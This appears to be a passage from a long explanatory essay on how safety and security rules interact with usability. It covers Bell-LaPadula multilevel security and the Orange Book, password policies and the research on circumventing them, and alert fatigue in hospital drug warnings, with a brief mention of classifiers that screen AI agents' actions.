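$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

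As an illustration, both cars travel at 30 metres per second, $\rho$ is half a second, and $a$, $b$ and $B$ are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap is then about 39 metres. If the front car might stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap grows to about 95 metres.

The shorter gap is based on the assumption that the front car will slow no faster than its brakes allow. If that car hits a stationary lorry, 39 metres may not be enough. Mobileye accepts this because it aims for a car that never *causes* an accident, and holds that no car in traffic can guarantee never to be in one. The crowd planner likewise relies on pedestrians to make way. In both cases the designers made the system more usable by assuming that other people would behave reasonably, so safety depends partly on whether they do.

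### The missing model of permitted behaviour

All these methods start from a description of what is allowed. Ramadge and Wonham say they take the desired behaviour as given and haven't dealt with how to obtain it. Even with a description, the computation can be too large. Wonham and colleagues note that ten machines with five states each have about ten million combined states. Goorden and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, after thirty years of impressive academic results, the theory still lacked wide industrial acceptance.

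For open-ended AI tasks, there is often no description of acceptable behaviour to check transparency against. Nobody has written down every acceptable way for an AI agent to plan a holiday, or a rule for deciding when two answers to a question are equivalent. Developers often use classifiers to screen such an agent's actions instead. A classifier only estimates whether an action is harmful, so the best developers can do is measure how often it blocks harmless ones.

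Parts of an open-ended task can still have a precise model. There may be countless good ways to plan a holiday, but the rule "never pay twice for the same ticket" separates valid sequences of payments from invalid ones, and a monitor can enforce it without affecting the rest of the plan.

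## Military computer systems built around a proved security rule

Military secrecy seems well suited to a formal rule because documents and people already carry labels. The US classifies documents as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and staff hold matching clearances. At first, the armed forces used separate computers for different levels. In the textbook chapter *Multilevel security*, Anderson (2020) recounts how Paul Karger of the US Air Force got from a Confidential system to a Secret one. Karger logged off, walked across a yard to another hut, showed a pass to an armed guard and logged on again. He did this more than a dozen times a day.

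The Air Force wanted one computer that could hold data at several classification levels. Its Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Staff without clearances therefore had to use the same machine that held secret data. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE proposed the rules that became the standard solution.

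### No reading up, no writing down

Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the rules in simpler mathematics. Each subject $u$, meaning a user or a program acting for one, has a fixed clearance $c(u)$ and a current level $\ell(u)$ that never exceeds it. Each file $n$ has a classification $k(n)$. The simple security property covers reading:

$$u \text{ can read } n \Rightarrow c(u) \ge k(n)$$

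The star property adds two conditions:

$$u \text{ can read } n \Rightarrow \ell(u) \ge k(n) \qquad\qquad u \text{ can write to } n \Rightarrow k(n) \ge \ell(u)$$

A state is secure if all access that subjects hold in it meets these conditions, and a system is secure if every state it can reach is secure.

The ban on writing down guards against Trojan horses, programs that secretly do harm while performing a useful task. If a user cleared to Secret runs one planted by a spy, the program can read whatever the user can read. Under the first rule alone, it could then copy all of that into an Unclassified file. The star property prevents the copying even if nobody finds the Trojan horse.

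Both rules are prohibitions, so a computer that grants no one access satisfies them, just as a system that does nothing satisfies most safety properties.

### An officer's day

A logistics officer cleared to Secret might log in at that level to read an intelligence summary about a damaged bridge. A fuel depot then sends an unclassified message asking when its tankers should arrive. The officer can read the message because it is at a lower level. The answer is nine o'clock, which reveals nothing secret, but the system blocks the reply as a write from Secret to Unclassified because it checks only the labels and can't judge the content. The officer can send the reply marked Secret, but then the depot clerk, who has no clearance, can't open it.

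The officer can close the summary, drop to Unclassified and reply from there. If a question needs both the summary and an unclassified answer, the officer has to switch levels again, which is like Karger's walk across the yard, but without the guard. While at Unclassified, the officer remembers that an entry is missing from the Secret convoy log. The rule allows writing to a higher level, so the officer can add the entry, but can't open the log to check whether someone else already has.

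If a convoy must avoid a bridge for a classified reason, its drivers, who have no clearance, still need the new route. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* identifies this as the basic mismatch between the security rules and modern military work. Intelligence staff find targets and tell planners, planners brief field units, and field units tell their support crews. Each group tends to work at a lower classification level than the one before, but the rules let information flow only upward. Someone has to decide that the route can go out without the reason for it. Software can rarely make that decision, and a word-processor file may still contain text that its author thought was deleted.

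In some work, information does move from lower to higher classifications. At the Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon, programmers with Secret clearances were to write models that analysts would apply to Top Secret data, and Lipner cites informal reports that the controls were useful there. But in the Military Message Experiment, the Naval Research Laboratory found that an email system based on the model was almost unusable for messages at several classification levels, and hard to use securely.

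### Labels that only rise

A system can spare users the trouble of choosing a level by raising it for them. Under a high-water-mark rule, a session starts low and takes on the level of the most sensitive thing it has opened. If the session's label is $\ell$ and the user opens file $n$, the new label is

$$\ell' = \ell \vee k(n)$$

where $\vee$ gives the lowest label that covers both. Nothing in the rule ever lowers the label. If the officer opens the summary for ten seconds at eight in the morning, everything the officer writes in that session afterwards is Secret.

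Codewords, which restrict a document to people working on a particular subject, speed up the drift toward higher classifications. In Anderson's example, a program that reads Secret Crypto files and then a Secret Nuclear file will label all its later files Secret Crypto Nuclear. It can no longer write to the temporary files it made earlier at Secret Crypto. Anderson warns that unless designers take care, everything ends up in the highest compartment, or the system splits into thousands of small compartments that can't communicate.

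ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s, already used a high-water mark before Bell and LaPadula published their rules. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* describes its effect on users at a Pentagon command centre. A new file took the combined label of every file opened in the session, and its access list was the intersection of those files' lists. If one file was open to Adams, Baker and the officer, a second to Adams and the officer, and a third to Baker and the officer, only the officer could open the new file. In practice, the list soon shrank to a single name. Users would create or edit a file, close it, and find it inaccessible. Schaefer, who wrote the formal version of ADEPT-50's policy, says they found this confusing and frustrating.

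### Trusted subjects

Bell and LaPadula had provided a way to move information to a lower classification. The star property applies only to untrusted subjects. A trusted subject is a user or program exempt from it because somebody has judged that it will put information only where it belongs. Anderson's example is a word processor that helps an analyst edit a Top Secret document down to Secret. The logistics officer would need something similar to send the drivers their route.

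In principle, a designer could declare every program trusted. The system would then satisfy the star property trivially, since no untrusted subject would be left to break it. Real designers were more careful, but each exemption made secrecy depend partly on a program that the proved rule didn't cover. Anderson points out that the model can't be used on its own to verify such a program.

A trusted program can leak classified material even if it does its job correctly. Rushby describes a case in which a program is copying material between two files at the same level, say Secret. Meanwhile, another user raises the source file to Top Secret and adds Top Secret material, which the program then copies into the Secret file. Its designers had overlooked that a file's label might change during the copying.

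The processes that share the processor and disk among users at all levels also needed exemptions. A hostile program can send signals by changing how busy the processor or disk is. Schaefer says that every multilevel system contained such processes, and that nobody could verify them directly against the rules on information flow. Partly for this reason, researchers stopped calling their systems "secure" and began calling them "trusted".

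Lipner reports that critics considered the systems unusable without exemptions, but thought the mathematical model no longer guaranteed much once exemptions were allowed.

### System Z

A system can also fail in the opposite way, by meeting the definition of security without protecting anything. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) used an invented system, System Z, to argue that the Bell-LaPadula definition of security was inadequate. In Anderson's version, System Z follows the rules but lets any user ask the administrator to declassify a file temporarily. A clerk with no clearance could ask for the Secret summary to be declassified when nobody else has it open, and then read it.

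1. The summary is Secret and the clerk has no access to it, so the state is secure.
2. The administrator relabels it Unclassified. No subject holds access that breaks a rule, so the state is still secure.
3. The clerk opens the summary. An Unclassified user is reading an Unclassified file, which both rules allow.
4. The clerk closes it and the administrator marks it Secret again. This state is secure too.

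Every state passes even though the clerk has read the secret. The definition covers each state separately, so it does not cover the change of label between two states that let the clerk read the secret.

Bell and LaPadula had also proved a Basic Security Theorem. Roughly, if a system starts in a secure state and every step preserves security, it stays secure. McLean showed in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that the same theorem holds for models that are obviously not secure. Rushby describes one that reverses the star property, so subjects may move information only from higher levels to lower ones. The proof still works because it is an induction over steps and would work for any checkable property of a state.

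Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that a recent critic had confused two meanings of "model", the scientist's simplified picture of a problem and the logician's interpretation of a theory. According to Anderson, Bell also objected that System Z changes labels, which was not a valid operation in the model. McLean answered that the rules did not forbid changing them.

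Rushby's restatement gives each of them some support. Bell and LaPadula's 1976 report includes a command for changing a file's label, and the command stops untrusted subjects from lowering the label. Rushby notes that the command would satisfy the formal definition without this restriction, even though real security depends on it. Bell and LaPadula had seen the danger and guarded against it in their example commands, but a designer who worked only from the definition could leave out the restriction and still prove that the system met the definition.

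A further requirement, called tranquility, fixes this. In its strong form, labels never change while the system is running, which stops System Z at the second step. It also stops a subtler leak, in which a Trojan horse reads a secret file and then *raises* the labels of certain harmless files, so that an accomplice can decode the secret by seeing which labels changed. But it also prevents a session from starting at a low level and rising as the work requires. Users must choose a level before they know what they will need, and an overclassified file stays that way for as long as the system runs.

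Weak tranquility allows any change of label that doesn't violate a defined policy. Labels can then drift upward again under the high-water mark. A program may also lose access to a file halfway through a transaction, so most application software needs at least some rewriting to run on such a system.

### The Orange Book

In August 1983, a computer security centre at the US National Security Agency published criteria for rating commercial products, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The classes ran from D, for products that failed, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to hold individual users accountable and log security events. Mandatory labels and the ban on writing data to a lower classification level began at B1. For A1, the vendor also had to specify the design formally, verify that it satisfied a formal model of the security policy, and analyse it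 for hidden signalling channels. The proof didn't extend to the program code. Drafts had included a class A2 that required code verification, but the published version left it out because it was beyond the state of the art.

They expected vendors to pass at C2, add labels, and move on to the higher classes, but few did. Lipner's table lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and four were at A1.

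KVM/370 was a secure virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that runs several operating systems on one computer and keeps them apart. Schaefer says it met all the architecture and verification requirements for A1, the highest rating, but would have been rated D, the lowest. The lower classes required a system to track what each person did, and KVM/370's kernel couldn't distinguish between people using the same virtual machine. The evaluators wanted to allow only one person per virtual machine, which would have met the requirement but prevented people from sharing one.

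### Why Digital cancelled the VAX security kernel

The VAX security kernel was another virtual machine monitor, which Digital Equipment Corporation built for its VAX computers with the aim of earning an A1 rating. The rating would have given strong assurance that the kernel's design kept the levels apart, but much less about users at the same level because, as Schaefer explains, A1's formal methods do nothing to confine information within one level.

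Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990, before the kernel had received a rating. Lipner, who helped conceive the kernel, attributes the decision to an insufficient market and mentions neither usability nor export controls. Other vendors' behaviour fits his explanation, although a participant may prefer to blame the customers. IBM, for example, built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting company rather than keep marketing it. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not require mandatory controls and would not use them.

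Military demand was inconsistent. One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because only one existed, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Other buyers insisted on A1 for closed sites where Schaefer thought the lower B1 rating was enough.

Lipner doesn't say how much Digital spent. The centre didn't charge for evaluations, but vendors had to pay for staff and documentation, and then wait. When the meaning of a requirement was in doubt, a ruling took anything from weeks to years and usually added new requirements. Some vendors gave up because their hardware had become obsolete in the meantime. Schaefer concludes that this process drove vendors out, largely because they couldn't predict the time or the cost. Schaefer had been the centre's chief scientist, so this is partly self-criticism, which makes it more credible. Vendors selling abroad later had to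 go through a second evaluation in Europe as well, because many other countries adopted a rival scheme.

Some evidence suggests that usability mattered too, though none of it concerns the VAX kernel directly. Schaefer recalls intense resistance from customers, and says that new users found the consequences of the two rules confusing. The centre's own director and most of its office chiefs would not use any commercial product on its approved list. The star property can't fully explain their refusal, because they also turned down Windows NT, a C2 system that didn't enforce it. These accounts also don't separate customers who found the controls unusable from those who had no use for them, such as companies that don't sort their files into security levels.

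Usability probably had more influence on the centre's own policy. In the late 1980s the centre shifted its focus to C2 under the slogan "C2 by '92", and a 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner thinks the change probably came partly because the centre's leaders had come to accept the limits of the Bell-LaPadula model, including those shown by the Navy's email experiment.

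## Password rules and the limits of users' effort

The Bell-LaPadula rules compare a file's label with the clearance of whoever logged in, so they depend on the person at the keyboard being the login's owner. Brostoff and Sasse, in *Safe and Sound*, point out that such models make no allowance for staff who share passwords because the official procedure conflicts with their work. Such sharing is common enough in ordinary offices that researchers have studied its causes for more than two decades, and much of their explanation concerns users' effort.

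### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Employees based the decision largely on what they expected to gain and lose by complying. The researchers proposed that each person has a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort they will put into security. Every rule uses some of it, and compliance falls once the total passes the limit. A rule that seems trivial can therefore reduce compliance if it is introduced when employees are already near their limit.

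Suppose the employees of an invented company will each give security up to 20 minutes a week, and the company has three rules.

| Rule | Minutes a week per employee | Incidents prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| Use only encrypted memory sticks | 10 | 6 |
| Report suspicious emails | 5 | 4 |
| Lock the screen when leaving the desk | 4 | 2 |

The rules take 19 minutes a week and prevent 12 incidents. The company then adds a monthly password change, which takes 3 minutes a week on average and prevents one more incident. The total is now 22 minutes. The software enforces the password change, so employees have to save time elsewhere. Nobody checks which memory sticks they use, so they go back to ordinary ones. The company now prevents 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 incidents instead of 12.

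They could have made a better choice, but none that avoids a loss. If they stopped reporting emails, the company would prevent 9 incidents, and if they stopped locking their screens, 11. In general, if the new rule prevents $b$ incidents and employees respond by dropping a set of rules $D$, the change in incidents prevented is

$$b - \sum_{i \in D} b_i$$

where $b_i$ is the number that rule $i$ used to prevent. Here every old rule prevented more than the new one, so dropping any of them makes things worse. Meanwhile, the company's records show that everyone changes their password on time.

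Making a rule quicker to follow has the opposite effect. If the company bought USB sticks that encrypted files automatically, halving the time they take to use, all four rules would fit into 17 minutes and prevent 13 incidents.

Real employees don't have a fixed limit in minutes, and 17 interviews can't show whether compliance drops suddenly or declines gradually. Beautement and colleagues argue that an organisation can influence where employees feel their limit is. They advise organisations to use employees' limited effort on the rules that matter most, which requires knowing how much effort each rule takes.

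### Why employees broke password rules

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, had already found that effort was only part of the problem. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from a technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and a construction company.

Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. The other half left the question blank, so nobody denied it. Employees blamed rules that gave them too many passwords or made them change passwords too often. Some tried to comply by numbering a single password, as in name1, name2 and name3, but people confuse the items in such a series, so these employees wrote the numbered passwords down as well.

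Other rules didn't fit how people worked. The technology company issued individual passwords for work that teams did together, and staff shared them. The construction company used departmental passwords even for personal information such as email, and its staff objected strongly. They wanted more protection than the policy gave them, which suggests that users care about more than convenience.

Some employees didn't know what made a password safe. One thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess a wife's maiden name, although cracking programs routinely try lists of names. A lighter workload would not have corrected this mistake. The security departments followed a need-to-know principle borrowed from the military and told users as little as possible, then took the resulting bad passwords as proof that users were careless.

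Adams and Sasse also report that employees who had to get round one rule lost respect for the others and broke those more readily. If so, a bad rule can shrink the compliance budget as well as use it up. The interviews show that some employees saw it this way, but not how large the effect is.

### Unofficial security practices

People who break a security rule may still try to achieve its purpose. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each with US and UK staff of a multinational company. All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. But 53 said security measures had blocked their main work, and 47 said following the rules slowed it down.

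The researchers use the term "shadow security" for the alternatives that security-conscious staff devise when they think they can't follow the official policy. For example, one employee without an encrypted memory stick copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them after the transfer. Thirty-seven people wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used, and took some care over where they kept the list. Twelve kept working copies of files on their laptops because the connection to the company network was unreliable.

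Staff took these precautions in good faith, but some were weak. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents recoverable, so the employee with the memory stick was less safe than they believed. Other workarounds added no protection. Staff asked outside contacts to rename files so that they would get past the company's filter. Thirteen people described colleagues borrowing each other's accounts while waiting for access. One newcomer waited about four months for access and was about to leave by the time it came.

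Line managers often decided what was acceptable. Fifty-seven participants said their teams worked out what security messages meant by talking to the manager or to each other, but the three managers in the study said they had received no security training. Eight participants said the company ignored the problems they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a control is working.

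People complied more with easy rules. Nineteen said they complied because a rule took almost no effort or came with something they already did. For instance, people in a new wing with shared desks had to clear them every evening anyway, since they might sit somewhere else the next day.

The participants had answered an invitation in a company newsletter, which may have attracted people with grievances or people proud of their carefulness. The interviewers also didn't press anyone to admit breaking rules, so the counts may well be too low. The study is better evidence of what staff do when rules get in their way than of how many do it.

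### Forced password changes

Many organisations make users change their passwords every few months to lock out any intruder who has secretly captured one. This doesn't help against an intruder who does all the damage on the first day, but it should stop one who wants to keep coming back.

This works only if the intruder can't guess the new password from the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this with 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a change every three months. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that a server stores in place of the original. An attacker can't simply unscramble it, but can scramble a guess in the same way and see whether the two hashes match.

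The researchers cracked as many passwords as they could by ordinary methods, which left them with 7,752 accounts suitable for the main test. For each account, they took one cracked password as the old one and picked a later password at random as the target. Their program then made small changes to the old password, such as replacing a 1 with a 2, capitalising a letter or moving the digits to the front. They used four fifths of the accounts to train the program on which changes to try first, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

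The results depend on how many guesses the attacker gets:

- In an offline attack, the attacker holds something like an encrypted file and can guess without limit. The program found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds on average when it succeeded.
- In an online attack, the server locks the account after a few wrong guesses. A simpler version of the program could find 17% of the later passwords, with fewer than five guesses on average for each success. With a strict limit of five guesses, it found 13%.

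Users who had made a small change before tended to do so again, and the offline rate for their accounts rose to 63%.

The researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the accounts, mostly because they had cracked none of their passwords, and those users may have been more careful. Even if the offline attack had failed on all of these accounts, it would still have succeeded on about 31% of the total. Expiry does have some value, since it would have shut this attacker out of most accounts, but it provides much less protection than a rule requiring a "new" password appears to.

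It is less clear whether expiry also makes passwords weaker. Adams and Sasse thought so, but Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without expiry and couldn't check. In *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2018) analysed answers from 356 US workers recruited online. About 67% had modified their previous password to make their latest one, and only about 24% had created a completely new one. However, their answers gave no sign that expiry led them to choose simpler passwords or to reuse passwords from elsewhere more often. People may misreport such things, but the finding weakens the claim that expiry does direct harm.

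The stronger objection to password expiry is that it takes a lot of effort for what it achieves. Habib and colleagues cite a NIST survey of 4,573 employees of the US Department of Commerce, who had an average of nine work passwords each. NIST estimated that they spent 12.4 hours a year changing passwords on a 90-day schedule and 18.6 hours on a 60-day schedule, or about three hours for each round of changes.

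By 2018, NIST was already advising that systems *should not* demand periodic password changes. Under the current edition of SP 800-63B, part of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), systems that check passwords "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", but they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. In guidance on the earlier edition, NIST explained that attackers can apply the same common changes that users make to their old passwords, so expiry gives a false sense of security. It added that people have less reason to choose a weak password if they don't expect to replace it soon.

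The 2025 edition also bans rules that require mixed character types, because people respond to them predictably. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" instead. NIST relies more on the server, which must reject common or stolen passwords, limit guesses and store passwords in a form that slows offline attacks. A password must still have at least 15 characters when it is the user's only protection, but systems must let password managers fill it in.

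NIST's standards are compulsory only for US government systems. In 2018, Habib and colleagues noted that the payment-card industry's security standard and the international standard ISO/IEC 27002 still recommended regular password changes.

### When the records are false

An auditor at the University of North Carolina could have confirmed that the expiry rule was working, because the system suspended any account whose owner missed a change. The records were accurate, but they didn't measure whether the new passwords would keep an intruder out. Some workarounds also make the records false.

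Smith, Koppel and colleagues (2015), in *Mismorphism*, collected 296 examples of people circumventing or struggling with computer systems, from hospitals, banks, universities and elsewhere. They compare three things: what people believe about a system, what the system has in its settings and records, and what actually happens. Ideally, the important facts stay the same from one to the next. A mismorphism is a mapping between two of them that loses an important fact. In symbols, $z$ might be an entry in the records, $z'$ the event it describes and $\Phi$ a property that matters:

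$$\Phi(z) = \text{true} \quad \text{but} \quad \Phi(z') = \text{false}$$

At one bank, employees routinely logged in with the credentials of a dead colleague who had the right permissions. The log attributed their transactions to an authorised person, though that person had carried out none of them. An auditor who compared the log with the list of permissions would pass every transaction, and the more consistently staff used the dead colleague's login, the fewer irregularities the log would show. To detect the problem, the auditor would need a source that the workaround hadn't affected, such as the payroll.

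False records can also cause trouble for people who trust them. A university's travel system required a record of every trip but gave accounts only to certain staff, so students' trips went under their supervisors' names. When one professor tried to book a trip from Boston to San Diego, the system warned of a clash with a trip from Mexico City to Las Vegas that the professor had no plans to take.

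Not every workaround falsifies a record. A password on a sticky note leaves the log accurate until somebody else uses it. But Smith and colleagues apply their model to these cases too, by comparing what an administrator expects with what happens. If $S(x)$ is the security that the administrator expects from a setting $x$, and $S'(x)$ the security that results, then a stricter setting can give

$$S(x+\Delta) > S(x) \quad \text{but} \quad S'(x+\Delta) < S'(x)$$

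One example of this "uncanny descent" occurred at a university that made its passwords so hard to remember that many users stopped trying. Whenever they needed to log in, they reset the password by answering security questions with easily guessed answers. The hypothetical company with the memory sticks suffered the same kind of loss, but there the damage was to a different rule.

The collection can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers gathered examples to build a classification and many came from anonymous interviews. Their definition is also very broad, covering even a visiting speaker whose rental car wouldn't start because they had stopped for a picnic out of mobile range. A concept that fits almost any disappointment with a computer doesn't explain much by itself. It is more useful for prompting auditors to ask which facts a record is supposed to preserve, and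 whether users have a reason to break the link between the record and those facts.

### Is it rational to ignore security advice?

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Following the advice may protect them from an attack, but it takes effort every day, and that effort can easily outweigh the harm from the attack. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

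By this measure, the 12.4 hours a year that NIST estimated for password changes look far too high. If the attack that these changes guard against hits 1% of people a year, each attack would have to take up 1,240 hours of the victim's time to justify them, and no private user is likely to spend that long recovering an email account.

An office is different, because the person who takes the shortcut may not be the one harmed by it. If one stolen password exposes the files of several hundred colleagues, 1,240 hours of disruption is quite possible. In a shorter version of their paper, Smith and colleagues note that users may believe their actions affect only their own part of a system, when they affect other people's. Sometimes the user knows this. One employee whom Adams and Sasse interviewed used other people's passwords for certain transactions, so that those colleagues would get the blame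 if anything went wrong. This was rational for the employee but could have ruined a colleague.

Harm to others justifies asking for more effort than Herley's private user would give, but only for rules that prevent the harm. It doesn't justify a rule that an attacker can defeat by changing a 1 to a 2 in an old password. An organisation also pays for the hours that all its staff spend on security, so a fair comparison weighs everyone's effort against everyone's losses. An employee in a hurry has little reason to make that comparison, and neither does a security officer who answers only for breaches.

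An organisation can sometimes discourage a shortcut by making it riskier for the person who takes it. Smith and colleagues report that a security officer at a large pharmaceutical company suspected senior executives of giving their work passwords to assistants. The officer made the executives use the same password for their work accounts and their own salary and benefits records. Reusing a password is normally bad practice, but the executives shared their passwords less often because doing so would now expose their own pay.

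## Drug alerts and approval prompts that people stop reading

Responding to a warning takes much less effort than following a password rule. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, hospital software shows a pop-up alert. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert by dismissing it. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a large health system whose software interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their time, a small loss for a whole health system. That is less than five seconds per alert, which is too short to check whether a drug combination suits a particular patient, so staff can't have looked into many of these warnings.

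Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people must approve or dismiss many prompts. With clinical warnings, the usual term is alert fatigue.

### How a warning loses its effect

Suppose the doctors at a hospital write 1,000 prescriptions, and 10 of them would seriously harm the patient. The hospital's software flags 9 of those 10. It also wrongly flags 12% of the 990 harmless prescriptions, or about 119. The doctors therefore see about 128 alerts, 9 of which are correct.

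A doctor who investigates every alert will find nothing wrong about 13 times out of 14. After a few weeks, the doctor expects the next alert to be false too and begins to dismiss alerts before reading them. An unread true alert looks just like a false one, so the doctor dismisses it too. If doctors read a quarter of the alerts, they will catch about 2 of the 10 dangerous prescriptions.

Suppose the hospital switches to more selective software, which flags only 7 of the dangerous prescriptions but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The doctors read every alert because there are so few.

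| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Sensitive software | Selective software |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts | 119 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that doctors read | a quarter | all |
| Dangerous prescriptions caught | about 2 | 7 |

A specification that limited only the number of missed dangers would favour the sensitive software, even though it protects fewer patients. In general, if software flags a share $s$ of dangerous prescriptions and doctors read a share $a$ of the alerts, they catch a share $sa$ of the dangers. Replacing the software with a version that flags a smaller share $s'$, of which doctors read a larger share $a'$, catches more dangers when

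$$\frac{a'}{a} > \frac{s}{s'}$$

Here the right-hand side is 9/7, or about 1.29. The switch is worthwhile even if doctors read only a third of the selective software's alerts.

The formula assumes that doctors are as likely to skip a true alert as a false one. That may be too pessimistic, because an experienced doctor can recognise some trivial alerts at a glance. Whether overrides do harm therefore depends on which alerts doctors override, as well as how many.

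### Justified and unjustified overrides

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, estimated the rate at 90% and noted that it was high even where hospitals had already removed many alerts.

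But an override can be the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, and in most of them pharmacists or other clinicians judged the overrides. Doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The reviewers judged at least 63% of allergy-alert overrides appropriate in every study that assessed them, but for drug interactions the share ranged from 0% to 95%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with between 3.2% and over 90% of overrides inappropriate. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients, so readers can infer very little about harm from an override rate alone.

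Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined about 16,000 alerts at an academic health centre with a new record system. Doctors overrode nearly 96% of them, and reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides they checked appropriate. That figure is misleading for the centre as a whole because the reviewers checked all 193 overrides of the most severe alerts but only 371 of the other 15,125. They judged 68.7% of those 371 appropriate, but only one of the 193.

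Weighting the two groups by their real sizes raises the share of overrides that were appropriate to about 68%. Out of every 1,000 alerts at this centre, doctors heeded about 43, overrode about 650 with good reason and about 310 without it. Almost none of the overrides involving the most dangerous combinations were justified. When patients went on to receive the drugs, 9.4% of the inappropriate overrides led to an adverse drug event, compared with 4.3% of the appropriate ones.

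A doctor can read a warning carefully and still make the wrong decision, so these figures don't prove that the doctors had stopped reading. Better evidence comes from *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, which covers 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of the alerts about reactions that were not life-threatening, such as a rash, and 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening ones. Some of the allergy records were probably wrong. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that alerts often list an allergy to a drug the patient has taken six times during the same hospital stay. Even so, such a small difference between the two rates is hard to explain if doctors were weighing each alert.

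In Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of 150 prescribers at a Japanese university hospital said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them, and 81% said there were too many. Only a quarter of the hospital's doctors and dentists replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Still, 39% of the prescribers said an alert had helped them prevent a critical error, which is a good reason not to switch the whole system off.

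### When doctors override an alert but still act on it

A doctor can also dismiss the pop-up and deal with the danger later. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed 154 hospital patients in Geneva whose doctors had overridden a warning about the QT interval. The interval is a measurement of the heart's electrical cycle, and some drugs lengthen it enough to risk a fatal rhythm disturbance. Within a week, 138 of the patients had an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the interval. Three had results bad enough that doctors changed their treatment. None of the 154 developed the rhythm disturbance.

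A log of overrides would count all 154 as ignored warnings. Concluding that the alerts prompted the ECGs would also go too far, because only five of the ECG orders gave QT risk as the reason, and hospitals perform the test for many other reasons.

The study also shows how easily software produces alerts of little value. The software added up the risks of every drug on a patient's prescription, including drugs to take only when needed, whether or not the patient had recently taken them. If it had left those drugs out, it would have produced only 82 of the 154 alerts.

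Doctors respond differently to a well-aimed alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken a painkiller of this kind before, but only about 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. Doctors who dismissed the alerts without reading them would not have produced that difference. They seem to have reasoned that a patient who had coped with the drug before would cope with it again, which may or may not be true for these patients.

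### Why hospitals keep alerts that nobody reads

Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including doctors who receive alerts and staff who design and approve them. The information systems administration counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of whether clinicians found it helpful or accepted it, or whether patients did better.

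A drug alert can be correct and still not help the doctor treat the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a system whose alerts were mostly correct in content, though many were irrelevant to the patient concerned.

Safety leaders and the companies that sell collections of alerts also have more to fear from a missing alert than from an unnecessary one, and neither group has to click through the alerts. Staff told Khan and Schnipper that safety leaders worried about a patient safety event or a reprimand from the hospital's accreditor. The researchers add that the companies want a complete set so that nobody can fault them for leaving something out.

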